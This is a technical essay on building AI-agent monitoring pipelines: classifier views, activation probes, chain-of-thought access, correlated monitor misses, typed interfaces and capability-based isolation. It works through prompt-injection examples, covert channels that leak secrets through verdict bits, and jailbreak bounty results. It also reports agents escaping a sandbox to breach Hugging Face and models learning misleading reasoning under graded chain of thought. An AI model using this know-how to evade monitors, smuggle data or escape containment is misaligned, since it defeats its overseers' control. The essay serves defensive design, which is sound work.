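The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older pair, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If both systems had the same true rate, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable a little under 5% of the time. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because queries aren't independent, and one person with a promising idea sends many variants of it.

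Other measurements also suggest that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused fewer requests in ordinary use (0.038% against 0.073%), so its robustness didn't come from blocking more requests.

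The improvement can't be attributed to the wider view alone, though. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, and the guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of guarded model mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two-stage system, they also used newer classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria.

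The wider view probably accounts for part of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues did no special training for the exchange classifier. They took their ordinary input classifier and let it read the reply as well. And no classifier can decode a reply if the key is in a prompt it never receives. Still, expert attackers outside the bounty programme later found ways through the two-stage system on a broad range of questions, with much effort and automated tools.

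An exchange classifier has to read text written by the person it guards against, because the prompt can change what the reply means. An agent's explanation of a shell command doesn't change what the command does, so auto mode can leave the explanation out of what its monitor reads.

### Activations are a broad grant

An activation probe needs a new row in the inventory, because the activations it reads depend on everything the model has read so far, including private files, fetched pages and its own reasoning. An engineer who gives a probe access to activations therefore can't keep the fetched pages from affecting what it reads.

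The probe returns only a score, but any other code that can reach the activations is a risk, because an attacker might use them to recover private text. The arrangement that gives the least access runs the probe beside the model, discards the activations and passes on only the score.

Restricting a monitor's access further, to only some of the model's layers, weakens detection. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break Claude's safeguards. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Each version that read fewer layers did worse. Restricting the layers would also save little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

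Researchers have given different answers on whether attackers can fool a probe more easily than a separate classifier. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), warns that a probe might do worse under direct attack because it is part of the model the attacker is manipulating, but does not test this.

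The system in the table's last row did face direct attack. Its probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to an exchange classifier. For those cases, the final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is encouraging, but the probe and classifier were tested together, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would resist attack alone.

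### Who should read a model's reasoning

Auto mode withholds the agent's reasoning (its chain of thought) from the action classifier, while OpenAI's monitors read it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes activation classifiers that check every token and send suspicious activity to automated investigators, which read the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

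NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which describes the October 2026 version, adds that a random 5% of the activity the probes clear also goes to a reviewer model. Without this sample, the better-informed monitors would never examine activity that the probes cleared by mistake. Activity from reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes because of their sensitivity and goes straight to the reviewer.

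The wide view suits misbehaviour that develops over hours. A command that lists the machines on a network may look routine, and only the commands before and after it reveal an intrusion. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

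OpenAI built the system in response to that incident, so its success in the replay is less impressive than catching a new incident. The system did that too in September, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

OpenAI had already extended its monitoring from single actions to whole sequences after failures in its internal use of a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed a small set of those cases with its new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. None of these results separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the longer record.

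There is still a good argument for letting a monitor read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Anthropic regards monitoring with and without the reasoning as complementary, because a monitor that reads only actions can catch a model that conceals its reasons, while one that reads the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look innocent.

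An operator can combine a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning with one that doesn't, provided the reasoning can only count against the agent. The action gate decides whether to block an action without seeing the reasoning. A separate investigator reads the reasoning and can raise an alarm, but it cannot overturn a block. The operator can then catch incriminating reasoning without letting a persuasive explanation influence the gate.

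OpenAI also withholds reasoning from some programs, for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and the scores determine what the model learns to do more often. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders reward the reasoning itself, models may learn to write misleading reasoning, according to OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Monitors would then lose a useful source of evidence.

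Auto mode removes the agent's text so that it can't influence the classifier, whereas OpenAI's rule hides reasoning from graders so that training doesn't shape the reasoning. A company can therefore consistently show reasoning to its monitors and hide it from its graders, as long as the monitors' verdicts don't end up as training rewards.

The rule is easy to break by mistake. Graders had access to the reasoning during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but an accident like this is a reason to list graders in the access inventory too, with an explicit blank in the row for reasoning.

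### When two monitors miss the same thing

An operator who adds a second monitor hopes that it will catch what the first one misses. How often it does so depends on how far their errors overlap. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of harmful actions that two monitors miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. If either monitor can stop an action, the share that gets past both is

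$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their errors are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), both miss the same case 1% of the time. If they always fail together ($\rho=1$), both miss 10%, so the second monitor adds nothing. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate to 2.8%, nearly three times the rate for independent errors.

The combined miss rate rises if both monitors must flag an action before it is stopped, as is usual in a cascade, where the second monitor reads only what the first one flags. Harm then gets through if either monitor misses it, which happens 19% of the time for two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harm. In the auto-mode table, missed overreaching actions likewise rise from 6.6% to 17% once the second stage can overturn the first. Anthropic accepts these misses because the second stage also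 removes most of the false alarms.

The study of 1,053 testers includes enough data to check whether people and a classifier miss the same commands. Auto mode, the classifier, blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, which means both caught 137 and both missed 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people were more likely to miss a command if the classifier missed it too. Requiring approval from both would have cut the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%, and people would have had to approve many commands by hand.

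Monitors duplicate each other less if they work from different material. Cunningham and colleagues compared several monitors' scores on recorded attacks and found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, although all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also worked better than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. However, the recorded attacks didn't target these combinations, and a determined attacker will look for inputs that every monitor misses.

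A single passage may sway two monitors that read the same web page. Giving them different text removes this shared weakness but can leave each with too little context. The old input and output classifiers had no text in common, and attackers beat both by ensuring that neither received enough text to recognise the harm. At least one monitor therefore needs all the text that gives the judged item its meaning, and the others can then read different text.

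### Matching the view to the decision

An engineer can choose what a monitor reads by checking who wrote each available text and whether the monitor's decision depends on it. The monitor always needs the item it judges and any context required to understand that item. If the decision depends on what someone wants, the monitor also needs that person's instructions. Facts that ordinary code can look up are usually safe to add. The engineer should leave out text written by anyone who would benefit from a particular verdict, unless the monitor cannot decide without it.

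When reading hostile text is necessary, a separate monitor should do it, and its verdict should only be able to make the outcome stricter. The exchange classifier fits this pattern because it can hold back a reply but cannot authorise an email.

For the email assistant, the choices look like this:

| Text | Who can shape it | Action gate | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user | Only the addresses in it | Yes, because it can change what the reply means |
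| Tool call | The assistant | Yes, because the gate judges it | No |
| Model reply | The assistant | No | Yes, because the classifier judges it |
| Model reasoning | The assistant | No, because it argues for the call | No |
| Fetched page | Strangers | No | No; a separate classifier reads it in doubtful cases |
| Facts looked up by ordinary code | The operator | Yes, if its rule uses them | Yes, if they affect the verdict |

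The gate treats the user's message as an instruction, because Dana decides who receives her email, but the exchange classifier treats it as evidence, because the user may be seeking help with a weapon.

The assistant can now send Dana's contract without the gate reading the supplier's page. A short program fetches the page from the website she named, extracts the email addresses and gives the gate only that list, so hidden instructions on the page never reach the gate. Someone could still have replaced the supplier's address on the page with their own, and the gate can't detect that, so the assistant should show Dana the address and ask her to confirm it before sending the contract.

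## Restricting what components can say to one another

The program that extracts email addresses from the supplier's page protects the action gate because it returns only addresses. If the company had instead used a language model to describe the page in a paragraph, the page's hidden instructions could have shaped that paragraph. The attacker's message would then have reached the gate from a component inside the company's own pipeline.

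Withholding hostile text from one monitor achieves little if another component can pass the text along. A typed interface between components prevents this by accepting only data of a declared form, such as a number or one value from a fixed list.

### How a written verdict carries an injection

Suppose the company replaces the fixed rules in its account service with a language model that reads the monitors' verdicts and decides whom to suspend, and the classifier that reads fetched pages in doubtful cases writes its verdict as a short paragraph. Someone plants an instruction on a page telling any classifier to end its report with "the account holder has confessed to fraud, suspend at once". The report becomes part of the prompt for the model that decides on suspensions, and that model may obey the attacker's sentence. The classifier's column in the access inventory still looks harmless, because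 the classifier itself can't suspend anyone.

Teams of cooperating agents are already vulnerable to injections passed in their messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that these injections succeeded 31% of the time, and that filters on the system's inputs never inspect messages between agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes injections that spread from agent to agent inside summaries the recipients trust. Both papers concern agents rather than safety monitors, but a monitor's written report is also a summary of untrusted text.

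### Hiding text behind a variable name

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design for keeping untrusted text away from a powerful model. The design splits an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary code. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can use tools, takes its instructions from the user, and never reads the untrusted text.

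When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the resulting summary as VAR2, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model writes a reply containing "VAR2", and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply to the user. VAR1 and VAR2 are opaque variables, meaning that the privileged model can pass them along but cannot read their contents.

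This works if the privileged model doesn't need the content to choose its next step. An account service that received only the name VAR2 couldn't decide anything. Willison allows an exception that suits monitors well. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets text through would undo the protection. Opaque variables also don't control what the quarantined model writes. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that an injection can still corrupt an answer, which may then depend on anything in the query, including secrets. If the privileged model emails VAR2 to someone, it could send a secret it has never read. CaMeL, a later system from Google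 DeepMind, also checks where each value may go, which Willison welcomed as a fix for a flaw in his pattern.

### Three agents that exchange numbers and choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) turns Willison's exception into a general method. It builds on the OpenSSH developers' privilege separation, with a quarantined agent in place of the unprivileged process. The quarantined agent may return integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. It can combine several of these in one message, but it cannot send free text for the privileged agent to read. The privileged agent may send any information to the quarantined agent, since the quarantined agent has no power to misuse.

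The team built three agents, each with and without this protection. All three have to act on the content of untrusted text, so opaque variables alone wouldn't have been enough.

The shopping agent buys products on a simulated website, where hostile reviews can contain instructions. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on its relevance. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review claims that the product is a banned substance and orders the agent to leave the page.

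The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed set. It also stores a description of the meeting in an opaque variable, which the agent copies into the calendar without reading. The attacker asked for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions.

The bug-fixing agent repairs software from reports that anyone can submit. Its quarantined agent investigates the report and returns a bug type from a list of about 50, one of three difficulty levels, and a list of places in the code. Each place has a file number, a role such as "suspected source of the bug", and the first and last line. A planner that has never read the report writes three repair plans in plain language. A quarantined judge that has read the report then picks the best plan, but returns only its number. The attack told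 the agent to create an unrelated file.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The gains in the first two rows are probably noise, since they amount to only three purchases out of 500 and one meeting out of 100. But the protected bug fixer solved 42 fewer of its 180 problems. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much natural-language context matters in real bug reports. A report often describes what the software should do, but the quarantined agent can return only the fault's location and type. If a user complains that dates appear in the wrong format, the privileged agent can't learn the right format from "improper parsing, lines 40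 to 52".

Each test used one fixed attack text, so the zeros show little more than that the software worked as designed. The case for the method rests on the argument that a score from 0 to 10 can't contain an instruction. A hostile review can still cause the quarantined model to return a false score. Taking the median limits the influence of one such review, but not of a majority.

Restricting messages should hurt monitors less than it hurt the bug fixer, because monitors classify, and a fixed list of outcomes can hold most of what the next component needs. This is an inference from experiments on agents. The approach used for the judge that picks a plan by number could also give users a readable reason. The operator would write the possible messages in advance, and the classifier's category would determine which one the user receives.

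### A verdict with 120 possible values

For the email assistant, the exchange classifier's verdict can have three fields: a decision (allow, review or block), one of eight harm categories, and a severity from 1 to 5. A message that can take $N$ values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A free-text verdict of 200 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry far more:

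$$\log_2(3\times 8\times 5)=\log_2 120\approx 6.9\text{ bits},\qquad 200\log_2 95\approx 1{,}314\text{ bits}.$$

The free-text verdict has about 190 times the capacity. These capacities are upper limits on what an attacker with complete control of the classifier could send through the verdict.

An "allow" verdict needs neither a category nor a severity, so a stricter schema can omit both for that verdict, leaving $1+2\times8\times5=81$ possible values, or 6.3 bits. This reduces capacity only slightly, but the decision service no longer needs a rule for messages such as "allow, weapons, severity 5".

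The code that calls the classifier, not the classifier itself, should attach the request number and account number to the verdict, because it already has both. If the classifier supplied them, a ten-digit account number would add 33 bits to the verdict. The greater danger is that a fooled classifier could output someone else's account number, and the account service would then count the block against a person who had nothing to do with the conversation.

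The schema should also include a way to report failure. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several requests, the quarantined model has no tools and must return a single object that fits the schema. It may not add commentary or ask questions, and if it can't do the task, it returns a failure value where the schema has one. A monitor without such a value might produce an error message, and error messages often quote the text that caused them. The exchange classifier can return "review" for cases it cannot decide.

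Most model providers can enforce a schema while the model writes by allowing only words that fit it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas between an agent's steps because they remove the free-form channels that attackers use to smuggle instructions or data. The receiving component should still check each value.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system whose security policies can account for how much information a piece of data can carry. FIDES labels each piece of data with its source and type, and ranks the types from yes-or-no values, which can carry the least, through choices from a fixed list, to text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page influence an important action but block a sentence from the same page from doing so.

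Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that on any given run, nobody can tell whether a value admitted this way is the intended answer or a leak. They add that FIDES's own evaluation left the exception switched off. The objection matters for verdicts because even a single bit can do harm. Capacity limits stop a verdict from carrying new instructions, but they don't ensure that it is correct. If the gate releases an email whenever a classifier returns "yes", an attacker only needs to get the classifier to return "yes".

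### How a small interface grows

An integer with no upper limit can hold a message of any length. If A is 01 and Z is 26, "SUSPEND" becomes 19211916051404. A program that compares the number with a threshold won't decode it, but a language model might. Jacob and colleagues place no general limit on integers, arguing that numbers can't express a command, but they cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. A long integer can be read as a list of digits, so integers need a cap for the same reason. Their review scores are already limited to between 0 and 10.

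A decimal number can carry more information than it appears to. The monitor in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) returns only one of three labels and a confidence between 0 and 1. The label carries at most 1.6 bits. Computers usually store a decimal number in 64 bits, and a number between 0 and 1 in that format can carry almost 62 bits. If ordinary code rounds the confidence to one decimal place, only 11 values remain and its capacity falls to 3.5 bits.

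The amount of information a list can carry grows with the number of entries. A report containing 191 of the 120-value verdicts can carry more information than the 200-character paragraph it was meant to replace. The calendar and bug-fixing designs both let the quarantined agent choose the length of a list, so their protection depends on a strict limit on that length.

Some types are just text with a few punctuation rules. An email address can contain dozens of characters before the "@", enough for "security-team-approved-this-transfer". Such a name can't affect the email assistant's gate, but it could affect a gate built on a language model, which should therefore receive only a yes-or-no answer from code that has already compared the addresses.

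Separate messages add up as well. If an attacker can influence and observe $n$ verdicts, each with $N$ possible values, the total is at most

$$n\log_2 N\text{ bits}.$$

A six-digit password-reset code has a million possible values. Three verdicts with 120 possible values each could reveal it, since $120^3=1{,}728{,}000$, provided that the classifier reads the code, obeys the attacker perfectly, and returns verdicts the attacker can see. If the attacker can see only whether each message passes or fails, 20 messages are enough.

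Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this kind in CaMeL. CaMeL runs its security checks inside an ordinary retry loop, which the checks don't cover. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. A program that adapts each new attempt to the last result could recover the whole secret.

An operator can slow such leaks by limiting how many verdicts a session may produce before a person reviews it. The operator can also prevent the recipient from combining information leaked across several verdicts. A language model that reads a day's verdicts in one long conversation could combine it, but the decision service can't, because it handles each request separately and keeps no text.

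### Sending explanations to people

A code such as "block, fraud, severity 4" gives too little information to a person handling an appeal, who needs to know which passage caused the block and why. Language-model monitors can easily write such explanations. The judge in *LivePI* (2026), a test of agents against prompt injection, returns yes-or-no decisions with a short justification, which it writes as free text just after reading the full record of an attempted attack, including the hostile material.

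Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) shows what a record needs for later audits. Meta's system uses a classifier to label stored data so that other programs can apply privacy rules to it. A field called "age", for instance, may describe a person or set how long a computer should keep a temporary file. The classifier's output follows a fixed format, called a contract, with five parts: a category, a confidence score, a trace of the evidence behind the decision, the rule that matched (if any), and the versions of the context, rules and prompt.

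Fixed rules settle about 85% of Meta's cases, and a language model handles the rest. Both return results in the same format, so the programs that use them can treat them all the same way. In one review, engineers used the stored trace and versions to work out why a piece of data had received its label, without running the model again. Each classifier also answers one narrow question, and other systems combine the answers, which keeps every list of categories short.

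Meta's post deals with messy data rather than attackers, so a safety pipeline has to treat the five parts differently. Categories come from a fixed list, and ordinary code can fill in the rule and version numbers. The confidence score needs rounding, and it needs checking against human-reviewed labels before any decision depends on it, because Meta warns that the raw score is only the model's assessment of itself. The evidence trace is the part that can carry an injection if it contains free text.

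The email assistant can divide the record like this:

| Field | Permitted form | Who fills it in | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow, review or block | Classifier | Decision service, log writer |
| Category | One of eight | Classifier | Decision service, account service, log writer |
| Severity | 1 to 5 | Classifier | Decision service, account service, log writer |
| Request and account numbers | Existing numbers only | Calling code | Decision service, account service, log writer |
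| Rule and version numbers | From a fixed list | Calling code | Log writer |
| Explanation | Text, up to 500 characters | Classifier | Log writer, for human investigators |

The access inventory gets a new row for explanations, marked "yes" only for the log writer. The classifier returns its verdict and its explanation as separate outputs. The calling code sends the explanation straight to the log, so the decision service never receives it and can't forward it.

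The log writer must treat the explanation as data. If it copies the explanation directly into a plain log file, an attacker could include a line break followed by text that looks like another record. Storing the explanation as a single quoted field of limited length prevents this forgery.

Data can also leak from the pipeline through the screen where investigators read explanations. Willison describes an attack in which a model's output includes an image whose web address contains private data. When a browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's site. The investigators' screen should therefore display explanations as plain text, without images or working links.

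A persuasive explanation can also mislead a human investigator. The screen should show the explanation next to the original conversation so that the investigator can compare them, and label it as the output of a model that read untrusted text.

When the exchange classifier returns "review", the classifier that also reads the page does not need an explanation of what looked suspicious, because it can read the original conversation itself. An explanation could help, but it might also lead the second classifier to repeat the first one's mistake. In Meta's quality checks, three judges each return a label, a rationale and a confidence score. No judge receives another's rationale, and a majority vote decides the final label.

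Sending the position of a suspicious passage instead of its wording is only a partial solution. The bug fixer can safely receive line numbers because they point into the company's own code, but a position in a hostile web page would lead the recipient to the attacker's words. Only a component that is already allowed to read the page should receive that position.

Explanations can also reach a model long after the pipeline has handled the request. If investigators have a language model summarise a month's log, that model reads every explanation in the log. The model should have no tools, and its summary should go to people, not back into the pipeline.

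### What a refusal tells the assistant

When the action gate blocks an email, it has to report this to the assistant. Otherwise the assistant may tell Dana that the email was sent, or keep trying to send it. But an assistant that proposed the second email in the hotel example was already following the attacker's instructions, and they will still influence it when it reads the refusal. If the refusal explained the block by listing the approved addresses, it would give the assistant a list of Dana's contacts.

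Feedback to the assistant therefore also needs a type. The decision service could choose from four messages: sent, refused, refused until the assistant writes out every value in full, and refused until the user confirms. The third covers commands with unexplained variables, as in Claude Code. Each reply carries at most two bits, so if the service allows three attempts at an action, the replies give the assistant at most six bits.

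Even a plain refusal can reveal something private, because the gate's answer depends on the data it compared. In Dongol's example, a user named Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, but a hidden instruction makes her agent try to send some private data first. The gate allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees only the contents and order of the messages learns nothing extra. An attacker who also sees when each step happens can tell whether the data and the reply match, and so could one who sees which of the two requests the gate refused.

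Feedback to users needs similar care, since the user may be the attacker. Someone rewording a forbidden question could use a severity score to tell whether each version came closer to passing. Jacob and colleagues note that attackers can optimise strong injections even with access only to a model's outputs. Dana should receive a short message that the operator wrote in advance, with an appeals link, while the category, severity and explanation stay in the log.

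## Restricting what components can do

The exchange classifier returns one of 81 possible verdicts, so each verdict carries about six bits. If its process can also open a network connection, a bug or a tampered library could send the whole conversation to a stranger while the verdicts still looked normal. A typed interface therefore protects the pipeline only if the component has no other way to act.

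Suppose a programmer adds the classifier to the company's web server as an ordinary Python function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a verdict. The function runs inside the server's process, and operating systems grant permissions to whole processes, not to single functions. The classifier and every library it loads can therefore read the server's files, use the password for the customer database and contact any site on the internet.

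The company could instead run the classifier in its own process, with no network connection, no passwords and no files except the model. The caller sends it two texts and gets back a verdict. Both versions return the same verdict for the same text, so they score the same on an accuracy test. But if an attacker takes over the code, the first version exposes the customer database as well.

### A scanner that could read the release keys

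LiteLLM is a model gateway, a program that forwards an application's requests to various AI providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, a public repository of Python libraries. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code appears to have searched each machine for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). It then sent what it found to a web address that resembled the company's own. Willison (2026) lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets among the files it looked for. A gateway needs keys for the AI providers, but it does not need access to cryptocurrency wallets.

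The attackers probably got in through another program with too much access. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the automated system that built and published LiteLLM also ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. All the steps shared one environment, which stored the passwords for publishing releases in its environment variables. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read those passwords and sent them to the attackers.

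Like a monitor, a scanner reads something and reports whether it looks safe. Trivy needed access to the code it was scanning, but not to the publishing passwords. LiteLLM has since moved its tests, scans and publishing into isolated environments, and has begun to replace its permanent passwords with credentials that expire. The attack didn't reach customers who ran the company's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its libraries, because the image uses fixed versions and never fetched the malicious ones.

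Seven weeks later, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a library for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes code that steals credentials and spreads to every package it can reach. NIST's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* (2026) tells anyone who installed it to replace all credentials accessible from their machine. The library's maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems, which doesn't rule out theft by other routes. A user who had run the library in a process with no credentials and no network connection would have had far fewer credentials to replace.

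### Passing, narrowing, delegating and revoking

The access inventory lists what each component should be able to do, and object capabilities enforce that list through the program's structure. An object is a part of a running program that holds data and offers operations on it. Other code can use an object only through a reference, which it can get only by creating the object or by receiving the reference from code that already has it. An engineer can therefore work out everything a component could affect by following the references it starts with.

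In the email assistant's pipeline, a short start-up program holds references to everything. It opens the log file and gives the log writer a reference to it, so the log writer never handles a file name.

A reference to a file usually lets its holder read, write and delete the file. The start-up program therefore creates a small object that keeps the file reference private and offers one operation, which adds a line to the end of the file. The log writer receives only this object and can't get the file reference out of it.

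Components can also delegate part of their access. Suppose Dana appeals against a suspension, and a reviewer's program needs to restore her account. The account service creates an object that can restore only Dana's account and passes it to the reviewer's program, so nobody has to add the reviewer to a list of people with power over all accounts.

The reviewer shouldn't keep this power after the appeal closes. The account service therefore hands over a forwarder, an object that passes requests along only while a switch is on, and keeps the switch for itself:

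```
function lend(danaAccount):
    active = true
    forwarder = object with
        restore():  if active then danaAccount.restore() else refuse
    switch = object with
        off():      active = false
    return forwarder, switch
```

The account service revokes the power by calling `off`. If the reviewer's program has passed the forwarder to a colleague's program, that program loses access too. Revoking can't undo what someone has already done, or erase what they have already read.

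These restrictions fail if the language lets code bypass references. In Python or Java, any code can load a standard module that opens files, whatever references it has received. A few languages, such as E and Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevent this.

Even in those languages, it can be hard to tell what a piece of code can do. A function that looks harmless may hold a reference to a network connection that another part of the program passed to it. To guarantee that a classifier can't send data anywhere, an engineer would have to trace every such reference by hand.

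### Letting a compiler do the tracing

Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, has an experimental feature called capture checking that does this tracing before the program runs. Scala's compiler gives every value a type, such as text or number, and rejects programs whose types don't fit together. Capture checking extends the type with a capture set, which lists the capabilities the value may use.

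*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking to restrict AI agents. In their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), an agent writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT runs the program only if it passes the compiler's checks.

Suppose `f` is an open file. A function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has the type

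```
String ->{f} Unit
```

where `String` is the input, `Unit` means that the function returns nothing of interest, and `{f}` is the capture set. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capture set. Odersky and colleagues call such a function pure. It can't write to a file or send a message, because it holds no capability that would let it. A thick arrow, as in `String => String`, means that the function may use any capability.

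A capture set is an upper limit, so the compiler accepts a function wherever the limit includes everything the function uses. For a file `f` and a network connection `net`,

$$\{\}\subseteq\{f\}\subseteq\{f,\ net\}.$$

A pure function can therefore be used anywhere, but a function that uses `f` can't be used where the program requires a pure one. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that accepts only tasks with the capture set `{net}`. The compiler rejects a task that reads a secret file and sends it over the network, because the task also uses the file system.

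Pham and colleagues extend the feature so that a program can allow or exclude whole kinds of capability. A pipeline could define a kind that covers all outside communication and accept only functions that use none of it. The exclusion would also cover any connection type later added to that kind.

TACIT also limits how long a capability lasts. When an agent asks for access to a folder, TACIT creates a capability, passes it to one block of the agent's code and cancels it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later. The compiler rejects this because the returned function's capture set would include the expired capability. The compiler can't check everything in advance, so TACIT tests at runtime whether each requested path is inside the folder.

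Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat these checks, such as one that lets a programmer tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type without checking it. TACIT compiles agents' code in safe mode, a subset of the language that forbids such features. Code in safe mode can call a library only if the library's authors also compiled it in safe mode or vouched for it with the `@assumeSafe` mark. According to VirtusLab's *Safe Scala*, agents can't use that mark themselves, since they could then vouch for their own code. The official Scala documentation uses the mark on a mailer that asks the user to confirm every email before it calls an unrestricted mailer.

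Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language with this kind of tracking. The production-ready label applies more to the language than to the tracking feature, capture checking, which the Scala documentation still describes as "highly experimental and unstable".

### Working with text the agent can't read

TACIT keeps private data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can apply a function to the contents through an operation called `map`, but the function must be pure, and the result is also wrapped. An agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but it can't email the contract from inside `map`, because sending an email requires a capability. If the agent prints the wrapped contract, it gets back `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the text. Opening the wrapper requires a separate capability that the agent doesn't have.

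Agents usually need to do more with private text than count its words, so TACIT also gives the agent's code access to a second language model, which the operator trusts with that text. This model has no tools, and its input and output are both wrapped. The agent can ask it to summarise a contract and then save the summary to a protected file without reading the contract or the summary. Willison's opaque variables work in a similar way, but they depend on the controller never letting text through by mistake. In TACIT, the compiler catches such mistakes in the agent's code.

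### What the tests of TACIT found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator in an emergency. They ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper, and counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

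| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, injection trials (120) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Secure, malicious users (11) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Secure, all trials (131) | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed (120) | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

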